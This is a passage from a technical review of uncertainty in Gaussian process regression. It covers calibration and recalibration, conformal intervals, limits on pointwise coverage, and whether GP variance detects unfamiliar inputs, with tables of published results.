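A second cause is that the usual formulas treat fitted parameters as known, as HetNV does with its noise estimate. If a variance is estimated from only five independent residuals, an interval of 1.96 estimated standard deviations covers 89% of new values instead of 95%. More data do not always remove the problem. Pion and Vazquez cite a 2021 result by Hadji and Szabó that, for the squared exponential kernel with a length-scale chosen by marginal likelihood, the coverage of credible sets tends to zero for a large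 class of functions as data accumulate. Widening the sets or changing the estimator restores coverage, but only for sufficiently regular functions.

The noise may also not be Gaussian. Papadopoulos repeated the artificial test with noise ten times as large in a random 10% of the measurements, and fitted the parameters. The 90%, 95% and 99% intervals then missed 8.5%, 5.2% and 2.6% of the measurements. The fitted Gaussian was too wide for most measurements and too narrow for the outliers, and the two errors nearly cancelled at 95%, so checking only that interval would not have revealed the problem.

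In Pion and Vazquez's noise-free tests, average coverage depended heavily on the function. They fitted an exact GP with a Matérn kernel to six standard test functions, using 20 points per input dimension, and repeated each test 100 times. The 95% intervals covered 88% of test values for one function and essentially 100% for another.

### Recalibration

Kuleshov and colleagues correct a fitted model with held-out data:

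1. For each held-out measurement, compute its PIT value.
2. For each probability p, find the share R(p) of PIT values that are at most p.
3. Smooth R into an increasing function by isotonic regression.
4. In every new prediction, replace each stated probability p with R(p).

If only 80 of 100 held-out measurements fall below the stated 95% quantiles, recalibration relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. With enough independent data from the same distribution, the relabeled quantiles are calibrated on average. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight data sets tested, and that of Bayesian linear regression on six of them.

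Because R is the same at every input, this method can't correct errors that differ between inputs. It turns the constant-variance Gaussian in the two-level example into the pooled distribution in the second row. Average coverage rises from 92% to 95%, but coverage is 100% in one half and 90% in the other.

In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) let the relative widths change as well. They keep the GP's mean and compute the intervals from the variance formula of a second GP with its own kernel parameters. For each quantile level, they choose these parameters and a multiplier to keep the predicted quantiles as close to the mean as possible while the right share of held-out measurements falls below them. They require the parameters to change steadily from one level to the next so that they can interpolate between levels. They prove that the true probability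 is within 1/(n + 1) of the stated one, where n is the number of held-out measurements.

This bound warrants some caution because the kernel parameters and the multiplier are chosen using the same held-out data. A new measurement had no influence on the parameters, so it is not quite comparable to the held-out measurements, which did. The effect should be small with few parameters and many held-out measurements. Choosing the parameters on separate data would remove the effect.

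Capone and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets, using sparse GPs with 300 inducing points for the two largest. The table shows those two and one of the smaller data sets. The calibration error is the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed probabilities at 21 levels.

| Data | Method | Calibration error | Width of 95% interval | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GP | 0.041 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
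| Boston housing | Recalibrated | 0.0029 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| Boston housing | Second GP for the quantiles | 0.0030 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm), sparse | GP | 0.028 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm), sparse | Recalibrated | 0.00016 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm), sparse | Second GP for the quantiles | 0.00016 | 0.26 | −0.54 |
| Facebook comments, sparse | GP | 0.044 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Facebook comments, sparse | Recalibrated | 0.00043 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
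| Facebook comments, sparse | Second GP for the quantiles | 0.00044 | 0.60 | 3.6 |

On the housing data, the second GP halved the width of the recalibrated intervals and improved the density score. On the Facebook data, its intervals were about a third as wide, with nearly the same calibration error, but the density score was far worse than even the uncorrected GP's. Some measurements must have fallen where the narrow distributions gave them very little probability. That would be expected if the method had produced narrower intervals by missing more often where errors are large, as in the last row of the two-level table, but Capone and colleagues do not report coverage by region, which could show whether this happened.

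The second GP still assumes constant noise. Its variance depends on where the measurements lie, so it can't reflect a change in noise between two regions with equally dense data.

### Conformal intervals scaled by the GP's standard deviation

Conformal prediction turns the errors on held-out data into intervals with guaranteed average coverage, even when the model is wrong. The version that sets some data aside, split conformal prediction, works as follows for 95% intervals:

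1. Fit the GP to one part of the data.
2. For each of n held-out measurements, compute the score |y − μ|/√V.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. At a new input z, predict μ(z) ± q√V(z).

The guarantee holds if the new measurement and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among the held-out scores, so it is at most q with a probability of at least 95%. With fewer than 19 held-out measurements, the position in step 3 does not exist, and the interval has to be infinite.

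*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) shows that, for Gaussian intervals, conformal prediction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a multiplier q taken from the observed scores. This doesn't change the ratio between the GP's interval widths at any two inputs. In the two-level example, a GP with the correct standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 gives q = 1.96 and 95% coverage in both halves. If the GP's standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.6 instead, q is 2.74 and coverage is again 100% and 90%. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the need for a good model of the noise.

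The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets. For a single set of 100 measurements, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points, and for 1,000 by about 0.7. Setting aside 1,000 measurements from a million barely reduces the training data, so the split version suits scalable GPs. The guarantee no longer holds if new inputs come from a different distribution than the held-out ones.

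For small data sets, Papadopoulos uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. His method tries each possible value for the new measurement, adds it to the data and computes every measurement's score from a GP fitted to all the others. It keeps the values whose score is not among the most extreme. The leave-one-out predictions have a closed form. With A = (K + N)⁻¹, the residual for measurement i is (Ay)ᵢ/Aᵢᵢ and the predictive variance is 1/Aᵢᵢ. Each residual is linear in the trial value, so the ranks of the scores can change at only a limited number of trial values, and only those need checking.

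On the artificial data with outliers, the GP's 99% intervals missed 2.6% of points, while the conformal intervals missed 1.0% and were 35% wider. On records of 209 computer processors, the GP's 99% intervals missed 5.5% of points, while the conformal intervals missed 1.05% and were about 50% wider.

Strictly, the guarantee requires kernel parameters that were not fitted to the same data. Pion and Vazquez measured the effect of violating this requirement on a difficult function with six inputs. With parameters from an independent data set, the coverage of their conformal method matched the stated level on average. With parameters fitted to the same data, coverage was worse for small samples, but the difference nearly disappeared beyond 20 points per dimension. Splitting the data can harm accuracy far more than it improves calibration. With 60 points, using half for the parameters and half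 for prediction raised the RMSE from 0.30 to 1.03.

Their main experiment fits the parameters to the same data throughout. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals on the six functions. CPS-GP is a conformal method that produces a whole predictive distribution as a step function. BCR-GP keeps the GP's mean and replaces the normal curve with one whose spread and tails fit the standardised leave-one-out residuals. Its spread is deliberately cautious, and it has no guarantee.

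| Function | Inputs | GP | Papadopoulos's method | CPS-GP | BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Hartman | 3 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Dixon–Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% |

All three corrections bring coverage in the extreme cases much closer to 95%. The reported widths are harder to interpret. For Branin, BCR-GP's intervals were on average 1.9 times as wide as the GP's but had lower coverage. Since BCR-GP multiplies all the GP's widths by one factor in each run, this is possible only if a few runs with very wide intervals dominate the average.

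### The limit on guarantees at each input

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage without any assumption about the function or the noise. No useful method can do the same for pointwise coverage. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data, has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. Barber and colleagues restate this result, which comes from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman.

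The reason is that finite data can't rule out a small region where the noise is much larger. Suppose the noise is a hundred times larger in a region that contains one input in 10,000. With 1,000 measurements, there is a 90% chance that none falls in the region, and the data then look the same as they would without the extra noise. To be safe, the method would have to give very wide intervals there whether or not the extra noise exists. The same could be true of any other small region, and the noise in it could be larger still.

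Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population. Ordinary intervals with 99.5% average coverage meet it, because even if all the misses fell in a single group of the minimum size, they would affect only 5% of that group. For Gaussian errors of constant size, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can do substantially better. The requirement covers every group of sufficient size, including scattered inputs that nobody would think to group together.

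Guarantees are still possible for groups chosen in advance. The simplest method is to run conformal prediction separately in each group. In the two-level example, treating each half as a group gives intervals of about ±0.2 and ±2, with 95% coverage in both, even if the underlying model assumes constant noise. Coverage can still vary within a group. Each group needs at least 19 held-out measurements for a finite 95% interval, and many more for a stable one.

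Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as all balls in the input space that contain at least a given share of the data. For each input, the method uses the largest error quantile among the groups that contain it. The intervals can be close to the best of their kind when the family of groups is simple compared with the number of measurements, but finding the largest quantile may be impractical. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) proposes another intermediate target, which limits an Lᵏ norm of the miss rate over the inputs. In the two-level example, the constant interval's miss rates of 0 and 10% have an average of 5% but a root mean square (k = 2) of 7%.

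The alternative is to assume that the distribution of the measurements changes smoothly with the input. Neighbouring measurements then provide evidence about each point, and pointwise coverage can approach 95% as data accumulate. A log-noise process makes such an assumption through the length-scale of g. If that length-scale is much longer than the small noisy region in the example above, the model will confidently predict low noise there, and average coverage will hardly change because the region holds only one input in 10,000.

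## Whether the variance reveals unfamiliar inputs

Pointwise coverage can approach 95% only near measurements. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in the training data, so it has no measurements nearby, and held-out data from the same source contain no similar inputs on which to check coverage. Many users expect a GP to flag such inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026), for example, describes GPs as distance-aware and able to detect out-of-distribution inputs by their distance from the training data.

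This expectation rests on four premises:

1. Away from the training data, the model variance returns to its prior level.
2. Distance under the kernel tracks unfamiliarity.
3. The scalable approximation behaves like the exact GP in this respect.
4. The user keeps the model variance apart from the noise variance.

If all four hold, a high model variance marks an out-of-distribution input.

### The level the variance returns to

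With a squared exponential kernel, the first premise holds because the model variance equals the prior variance s² far from all data. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) bases a score on the related fact that the posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance.

But s² is usually estimated from the same training data. If the fit attributes nearly all the variation to noise, s² is small, and so is the model variance at every input. The variance also levels off a short distance from the data. In the one-measurement example, it is 0.98 at two length-scales from the measurement and 1.00 at twenty, so it can't distinguish a slightly unusual input from a very unusual one.

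Other kernels behave differently. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the kernel controls a GP's uncertainty outside the training domain. The model variance measures the spread among functions that remain plausible given the data, and a narrow prior may leave no spread. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an extreme case with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, the model variance is zero everywhere.

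A periodic kernel has a similar effect. With the kernel cos(x − x′), f is a weighted sum of one cosine and one sine, and its prior variance is 1 at every input. If we take 100 measurements with noise variance 0.1 at x = 0 and another 100 a quarter of a period away, they determine both weights closely, and the model variance falls to about 0.001 at every input, however far from the data.

That is correct if the function really is periodic, because predictions can then be reliable even at unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compared a periodic kernel with a squared exponential one on periodic data. The periodic kernel had a lower squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029), but its variance, unlike the squared exponential kernel's, did not show where the training inputs lay. They conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict.

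The variance can be a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs when the GP's kernel comes from a neural network. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its prior over functions becomes a GP with a kernel that depends on the architecture. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, used this correspondence to test the detection of unfamiliar inputs without error from approximate inference. They ran exact GP regression on inputs from two Gaussian clusters. With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation of f was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the standard deviation matched the clusters much less closely. They also sampled the posteriors of finite networks, which behaved similarly.

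Their two reasons are that the prior variance of the ReLU kernel is not constant and that its covariances don't appear to depend on distance. For example, multiplying the input of a ReLU network without bias terms by ten multiplies its output by ten, so a measurement at x also determines f at 10x. If the prior variance at x is 1 and the noise variance is 0.001, the model variance at 10x is 0.1, although the prior variance there is 100. At −x, which is much closer to x than 10x is, the model variance is 1.

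### Models that grow more certain far from data

Some scalable models do not return to the prior away from the data, even when they use bell-shaped functions that resemble the squared exponential kernel. The relevance vector machine, which Tipping introduced in 2001, writes f as a weighted sum of basis functions, typically one bump centred on each training input, and fitting removes all but a few of them. In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) showed that the model's error bars shrink as the input moves away from the data.

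Far from the centres of all the basis functions, their values are close to zero, and so is any weighted sum of them, so the model cannot represent variation there. In a sense the variance still returns to its prior level, which is also close to zero in that region.

The table shows this for the earlier example with one measurement and a noise variance of 0.1. The basis function has height 1, a width of one length-scale and a weight with prior variance 1.

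| Distance from the measurement | Exact GP | One basis function | With another at the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| Very far | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the repair that Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela proposed. For each prediction, they add one basis function centred on the test input and leave the rest of the trained model unchanged. The user has to choose the prior variance of the new weight. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela set it to the variance of the training measurements. Fitting it by maximum likelihood would usually set it to zero far from the data, because a basis function there doesn't help fit the measurements, and the overconfidence would return.

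The repaired model needs the whole training set to make predictions, so it is no longer sparse. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela intended it mainly to confirm their analysis. On house prices with 13 input variables, the repair lowered the average negative log predictive density from 0.469 to 0.408, while a full GP reached 0.219. On robot-arm data, the corresponding scores were −1.22, −1.33 and −1.74. The repair closed between a fifth and a quarter of the gap to the full GP on each dataset. Both test sets came from the same source as the training data, so they contained few of the inputs for which the repair matters most.

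The repair also depends on the shape of the basis functions. If they have the form log(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the centre, the added function is zero at its own centre, so it adds no variance there.

A GP with a squared exponential kernel avoids the problem because it is equivalent to a model with such bumps at every point of the input space. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela derive this by adding the covariances from evenly spaced bumps of width λ. As the spacing goes to zero, the sum becomes an integral of the product of two bumps, which is proportional to exp(−d²/4λ²). This is a squared exponential kernel with length-scale √2 λ and the same prior variance everywhere.

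A GP with inducing points can preserve this behaviour if its prediction formula includes the full variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) splits the model variance of a sparse GP into two parts. The projected part comes from uncertainty about the function values at the inducing points and vanishes far from them. The orthogonal part, called λ in the earlier sections, is the variation that the inducing points do not capture, and it rises to s² far from them. With an inducing point at the single measurement, the projected part is the middle column of the table, the orthogonal part is 0, 0.63, 0.98 and 1, and their sum is the exact variance. If software omits the orthogonal part to save time, the GP becomes a basis-function model, and its variance vanishes far from the inducing points.

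Liu and colleagues' two-process model includes both parts, for f and for g. They warn that GPz, the basis-function model in their benchmark, is of a type that usually underestimates the variance away from the training inputs. GPz also uses the same basis functions for f and g.

Random Fourier features fail in another way. They approximate the kernel with a fixed number of cosines of random frequency and direction. Cosines don't fade with distance, so the prior variance stays near its proper level. But a model with 1,024 cosines has only 1,024 weights, and a large data set can determine nearly all of them. The model variance then becomes small everywhere, as in the periodic example.

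van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated this on a one-dimensional function with a gap in the training inputs. With 1,000 measurements, a random-feature model had wide error bars in the gap. With a million measurements from the same distribution, its error bars in the gap were indistinguishable from those on the data. A model with inducing points had similar error bars in the gap at both sizes.

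### Distance, length-scales and many inputs

D'Angelo and Henning explain why the squared exponential kernel did well on the two clusters. The variance can be written as

v(z) = s² − Σ βᵢ(z) k(z, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ depend on the data and on z. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each training input and adds the bumps up. Loosely, the model variance is a constant minus the density of the training inputs. They add that the approximation is likely to get much worse as the number of input variables grows.

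The length-scales determine how much a difference in each input raises the model variance. Suppose every training measurement was taken between 20 and 21 °C, and temperature had no visible effect over that range. The fitted length-scale for temperature may then be 50 °C or 500 °C, since both fit the data about equally well. With 50 °C, a precise measurement at 20 °C leaves a model variance of only 0.15 s² at 40 °C if all the other inputs are equal. This low variance makes the input look fairly familiar, even though 40 °C is 19 °C above a training range only 1 °C wide.

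With many input variables, one unusual value also has less influence on the total distance. Suppose the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the length-scale is chosen so that two typical training inputs have a kernel value of 0.61. With a single variable, moving one input five standard deviations from the mean lowers the typical kernel value to 0.0015. With 20 variables, moving it that far in only one of them lowers the value to just 0.45. A shorter length-scale doesn't solve the problem, because with 20 variables and a length-scale of 1, two typical training inputs have a kernel value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and nearly every new input gets the prior variance, whether or not it is familiar.

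"Distance from the data" also needs a careful definition. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020, not the group behind the two-process models), calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average squared distance to the training data. It gives the GP with a squared exponential kernel as a classic example. But suppose the training inputs form two tight clusters, three length-scales either side of zero. The average squared distance is 9 squared length-scales at zero and 18 at either cluster, while the model variance is close to 1 at zero and close to 0 at the clusters. The GP therefore doesn't meet the definition, but its behaviour is better for detection because it responds to the nearest data rather than to the average distance.

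### Learned features that hide the difference

Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change nearly every number in it. Deep kernel learning therefore passes each input x through a neural network h and applies the kernel to the features h(x) and h(x′). The GP's variance can then reflect only distances between features. If the network maps a new input to the same features as a training input, a failure called feature collapse, the model variance is low no matter how different the two inputs are.

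Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that the training objective encourages a network to give different inputs similar features. The marginal likelihood contains the penalty ½ log |K + N|, which is lower when the rows of K are nearly alike. For two measurements with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 if their features are far apart and −1.61 if the kernel value between them is 0.99. If the two measurements agree, moving their features together doesn't worsen the fit, and the lower penalty raises the log likelihood by 1.62. An ordinary GP can get a similar gain only by lengthening its length-scales, which affects all inputs alike. A network can merge selected regions and discard any difference that doesn't help to predict the training data.

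The standard remedy is to require the network to preserve distances approximately:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Liu, Lin and colleagues obtain both in a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its own input. If every correction stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1, each block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. They limit α with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights whenever their largest stretching factor exceeds a bound.

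This guarantee is weak for deep networks. With twelve blocks and α = 0.5, distances may still shrink by a factor of 4,096 or grow by a factor of 130. In practice α is often set above 1, where the proof no longer applies. The benchmark *probly* (2026) uses 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and they also point out that layers that reduce an image's resolution don't satisfy the lower bound on distances.

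Another option is to train the features separately from the GP. *GP-Adapter* (2026) uses fixed features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, and fits small GPs for each class to a handful of example images. The marginal likelihood then can't merge features, though the fixed features may still lack whatever distinguishes a new kind of input.

### Unfamiliar or merely noisy

Even a perfect model variance is of little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs if the user looks at the predictive variance instead. Suppose f has a prior variance of 1. Input A is in a noisy region and has ten measurements. Input B is far from all the data, and the model predicts little noise there.

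| Input | Measurements | Predicted noise variance | Model variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| B | none | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The predictive variance is higher at A than at B, so a threshold of 1.07 would flag A and accept B. More data would not correct this, because the predictive variance at A can't fall below 1. The model variance, which is 11 times higher at B than at A, ranks them correctly.

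Constant noise can't cause this mistake, because adding the same σ² everywhere doesn't change how the inputs rank by variance. Modelling the noise more realistically therefore makes the predictive variance worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though it improves the intervals on familiar ones.

The expected noise variance of 0.05 at B is also suspect. The log-noise process g has no data near B either, so it reverts to its prior, with mean μ₀ and full prior variance. If that prior variance is 2, an expected noise variance of 0.05 corresponds to a median of 0.018. The value reflects the typical noise in the training data and contains no information about B, where the true noise variance might well be 1. If the prior variance of g were 4 and μ₀ the same, the expected noise variance at B would be 0.14 and the predictive variance 1.14. B would then rank above A, but only because of the prior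 variance of g, which is unrelated to how well the data determine f.

When the noise varies more slowly than the function, g returns to its prior farther from the data than f. If B lies two length-scales of f from the nearest data and the length-scale of g is four times as long, the correlation with the nearest measured input is 0.14 for f and 0.88 for g. The model then predicts roughly the same noise level at B as at the nearest data, and if that level is low, the predictive variance at B is misleadingly low.

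Henning and colleagues make the same point about classification, where users often measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. A blurred digit can have high entropy even when every plausible function gives it the same probabilities, so they measured only the disagreement between functions. Separating the variances this way assumes that the fit has divided them correctly, but sparse GPs often divide them incorrectly, as the results of Bauer and colleagues and of Jankowiak and colleagues showed.

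### Detection experiments with GP output layers

The best-known tests put an approximate GP on top of an image classifier. SNGP, the 2020 method of Liu, Lin and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with a GP output layer built from 1,024 random features. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar images were either house numbers (SVHN) or photographs of 100 other kinds of object (CIFAR-100). The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, averaged over ten runs.

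| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP, with both | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.964 | 0.888 |

SNGP did best on both tests, but on house numbers, spectral normalisation alone achieved most of the improvement, without any GP whose variance could grow with distance. The clearest support for combining spectral normalisation with a GP comes from networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers. The ordinary network scored 0.882, each component alone scored slightly less, and SNGP scored 0.923. SNGP also beat the ensemble, by 0.880 to 0.862, at recognising requests outside the 150 services that a chatbot covered.

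Van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the random features with inducing points and called the result DUE. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, an earlier deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the distance constraint and 0.959 with it. Its accuracy on familiar images was 93.6% without the constraint and 95.7% with it, so a fairly accurate classifier can be no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

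However, the two versions also used different network architectures, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the constraint. An ordinary network with the same architecture as the constrained version scored 0.932, which is 0.026 below DUE's 0.958. SNGP scored 0.940 and an ensemble of five scored 0.967.

None of these results tests the model variance by itself. DUE's scores come from the entropy of the predicted classes, which mixes in noise, and SNGP's come from the Dempster–Shafer metric. A regression test by van Amersfoort and colleagues comes closer. They predicted how much a medical programme would help each of about 750 children, and scored uncertainty by the variance of the predicted difference between treatment and no treatment. DUE's average error was 0.48 when they set aside the most uncertain 10% of cases, and 0.91 when they set aside a random 10%. For an ensemble of five networks,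 the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. In a harder version, the test cases differed more from the training cases and they set aside half. DUE's error was then 1.05 when they removed the most uncertain half, and 1.63 when they removed a random half.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and says it matches an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs with close to the computation of one network. It adds that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty that arises because separate training runs would reach different solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained networks on images of white blood cells or of amyloid plaques and tested them on other data sets. SNGP gave the unfamiliar images higher entropy and separated them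 from familiar ones better than an ordinary network did. Such tests may be easier than recognising one unusual cell in a familiar kind of image, because whole data sets can differ in staining or magnification as well as in content.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares each method's uncertainty with the extra loss expected from not knowing the true function, which its benchmark provides. This avoids having to choose unfamiliar data. The correlation was 0.65 for a variant of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning. The two methods have different output layers, and spectral normalisation also acts as ordinary regularisation, so distance preservation is only one possible explanation for the gap.

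D'Angelo and Henning propose drawing inputs from regions where the model variance is low and checking whether they resemble the training data, because no collection of unfamiliar data sets can cover everything that differs from the training data. They looked at such regions for a GP with a ReLU kernel, trained on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits. The points of lowest variance were not always images of digits, and one image of clothing had a much lower variance than one of the test digits. They had picked these two images as extremes, so the pair shows that the variance ranges for clothing and digits overlap, but not how often the variance fails.

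### What detection methods measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better approximations can't solve the problem. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods instead measure whether the features are unusual, and methods based on class probabilities measure whether the label is in doubt. Training a network only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either.

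In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Distance in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.537, because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. This feature collapse occurred without a GP, but a GP on the same features would have the same difficulty. To find the best result any feature-based method could achieve, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a set of unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones.

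Methods based on class probabilities confused familiar and unfamiliar images in both directions. Many familiar photographs show several objects, so their labels are ambiguous, and the methods separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is another form of the confusion between inputs A and B. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks.

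Li and colleagues also reject model uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior over a network's parameters narrows, and with unlimited data no uncertainty remains. A detector based on that uncertainty would then classify no input as unfamiliar. They confirmed the trend by training a Bayesian output layer on fixed features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of a network with no model uncertainty.

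This objection is decisive for models with a fixed number of parameters, including those with random features, but it does not apply to an exact GP with a squared exponential kernel and a fixed length-scale. In such a GP, more data lowers the variance on familiar inputs but leaves it at s² far from them, so the contrast grows. The inducing-point model of van Amersfoort and colleagues kept its wide error bars with a million measurements for the same reason. The objection about features still applies, because no amount of data restores a difference that the network has discarded.

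*Position* (2026) shows that the number of members in an ensemble limits the standard measure of their disagreement, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. With five members, it can't exceed log 5, or about 1.6. The paper concludes that such scores can't reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, even under large shifts, and recommends estimating the density of the inputs on a graded scale. A GP's variance also levels off, at s², so it can't grade inputs more than a few length-scales from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of model uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found that mutual information detected unfamiliar images best, but cautions that this can depend on the shift.

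Even a perfect density estimate would not detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Li and colleagues draw familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by their density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by their value gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right, and an input at −2 is a rare familiar one that a density score would wrongly flag. A user who doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will appear can't choose the better score in advance.

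For regression, the origin of an input often doesn't matter. A rare input from the familiar distribution and an equally isolated one from elsewhere both have few measurements nearby, so f is equally uncertain at both. The model variance measures this uncertainty, so it is better evidence that the data leave a prediction undetermined than that the input came from a new source.

### Why good calibration on familiar data is not enough

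In the table of basis functions above, the exact GP and the model with one basis function have the same variance at the measured input. Far away, the exact GP has a variance of 1 and the other model has a variance of 0. No test on familiar inputs can show which is right, because calibration, coverage and density scores are averages over the test inputs, and a region with no test inputs doesn't affect them. Conformal intervals have the same limitation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore consider the test likelihood useless for comparing models that may suffer from feature collapse.

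Liu, Lin and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from one region do not determine how inputs relate to labels elsewhere. For classification, they show that the prediction with the best worst-case score outside the familiar region gives every class the same probability. Regression has no equivalent, because no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. The GP's default, a variance of s² around the prior mean, assumes that f varies about as much in the new region as in the old one. If f varies ten times as much there, the variance may still correctly flag the input as unfamiliar, but the error bars will be ten times too narrow.

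### When the function itself changes

The posterior variance does not reveal when familiar inputs start to produce different outputs, for example after someone replaces a sensor or a machine part wears out. This is because the variance does not depend on the measured outputs, as *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) restates.

Suppose a GP has 100 measurements at one input, each with a noise variance of 0.1, so the model variance is 0.001 and the predictive variance is 0.101. If the true function value then rises by 2, the next measurement will lie about six predicted standard deviations from the mean, but the prediction made before that measurement will not reflect the change. With the GP's parameters fixed, adding the measurement to the data moves the mean by only 0.02 and slightly reduces the model variance. Further measurements near the new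 value keep reducing the model variance, even though they are evidence against the GP's prediction.

A log-noise process does respond to the change, but it models the change as noise. After another 100 measurements at the new level, the data at this input consist of two groups that lie 2 apart, and their overall variance is about 1.1. The predictive variance rises to about 1.1, while the model variance is only 0.006 and the mean lies halfway between the old and new values. This split between the two variances suggests that further measurements would help little, when the user should in fact discard the old ones. Plotting the residuals in time order would reveal the change, because they would jump at one moment instead of scattering throughout.

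## Deciding when to withhold a prediction or gather more data

A user who doubts a prediction can use it anyway, withhold it or collect more data. The decision to withhold it depends on whether it is unreliable, meaning that its expected error is large for any reason, not on whether the input is unfamiliar. High noise makes predictions unreliable even in the middle of the training data. A GP with the right periodic kernel can also predict reliably far from its training data.

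For a new measurement at x, the expected squared error of a prediction μ(x) is

(f(x) − μ(x))² + noise variance at x

The first term is unknown, but if the model is correct, its average over the posterior is the model variance, so the expected squared error is the predictive variance. In the previous section, ranking by predictive variance put the noisy input A above the unfamiliar input B. This ranking is right for withholding predictions, because the expected error is larger at A, even though it was wrong for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the user wants to know f itself rather than the next measurement, the noise term drops out, and the prediction at B is the one to withhold.

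### The best rule for a fixed share

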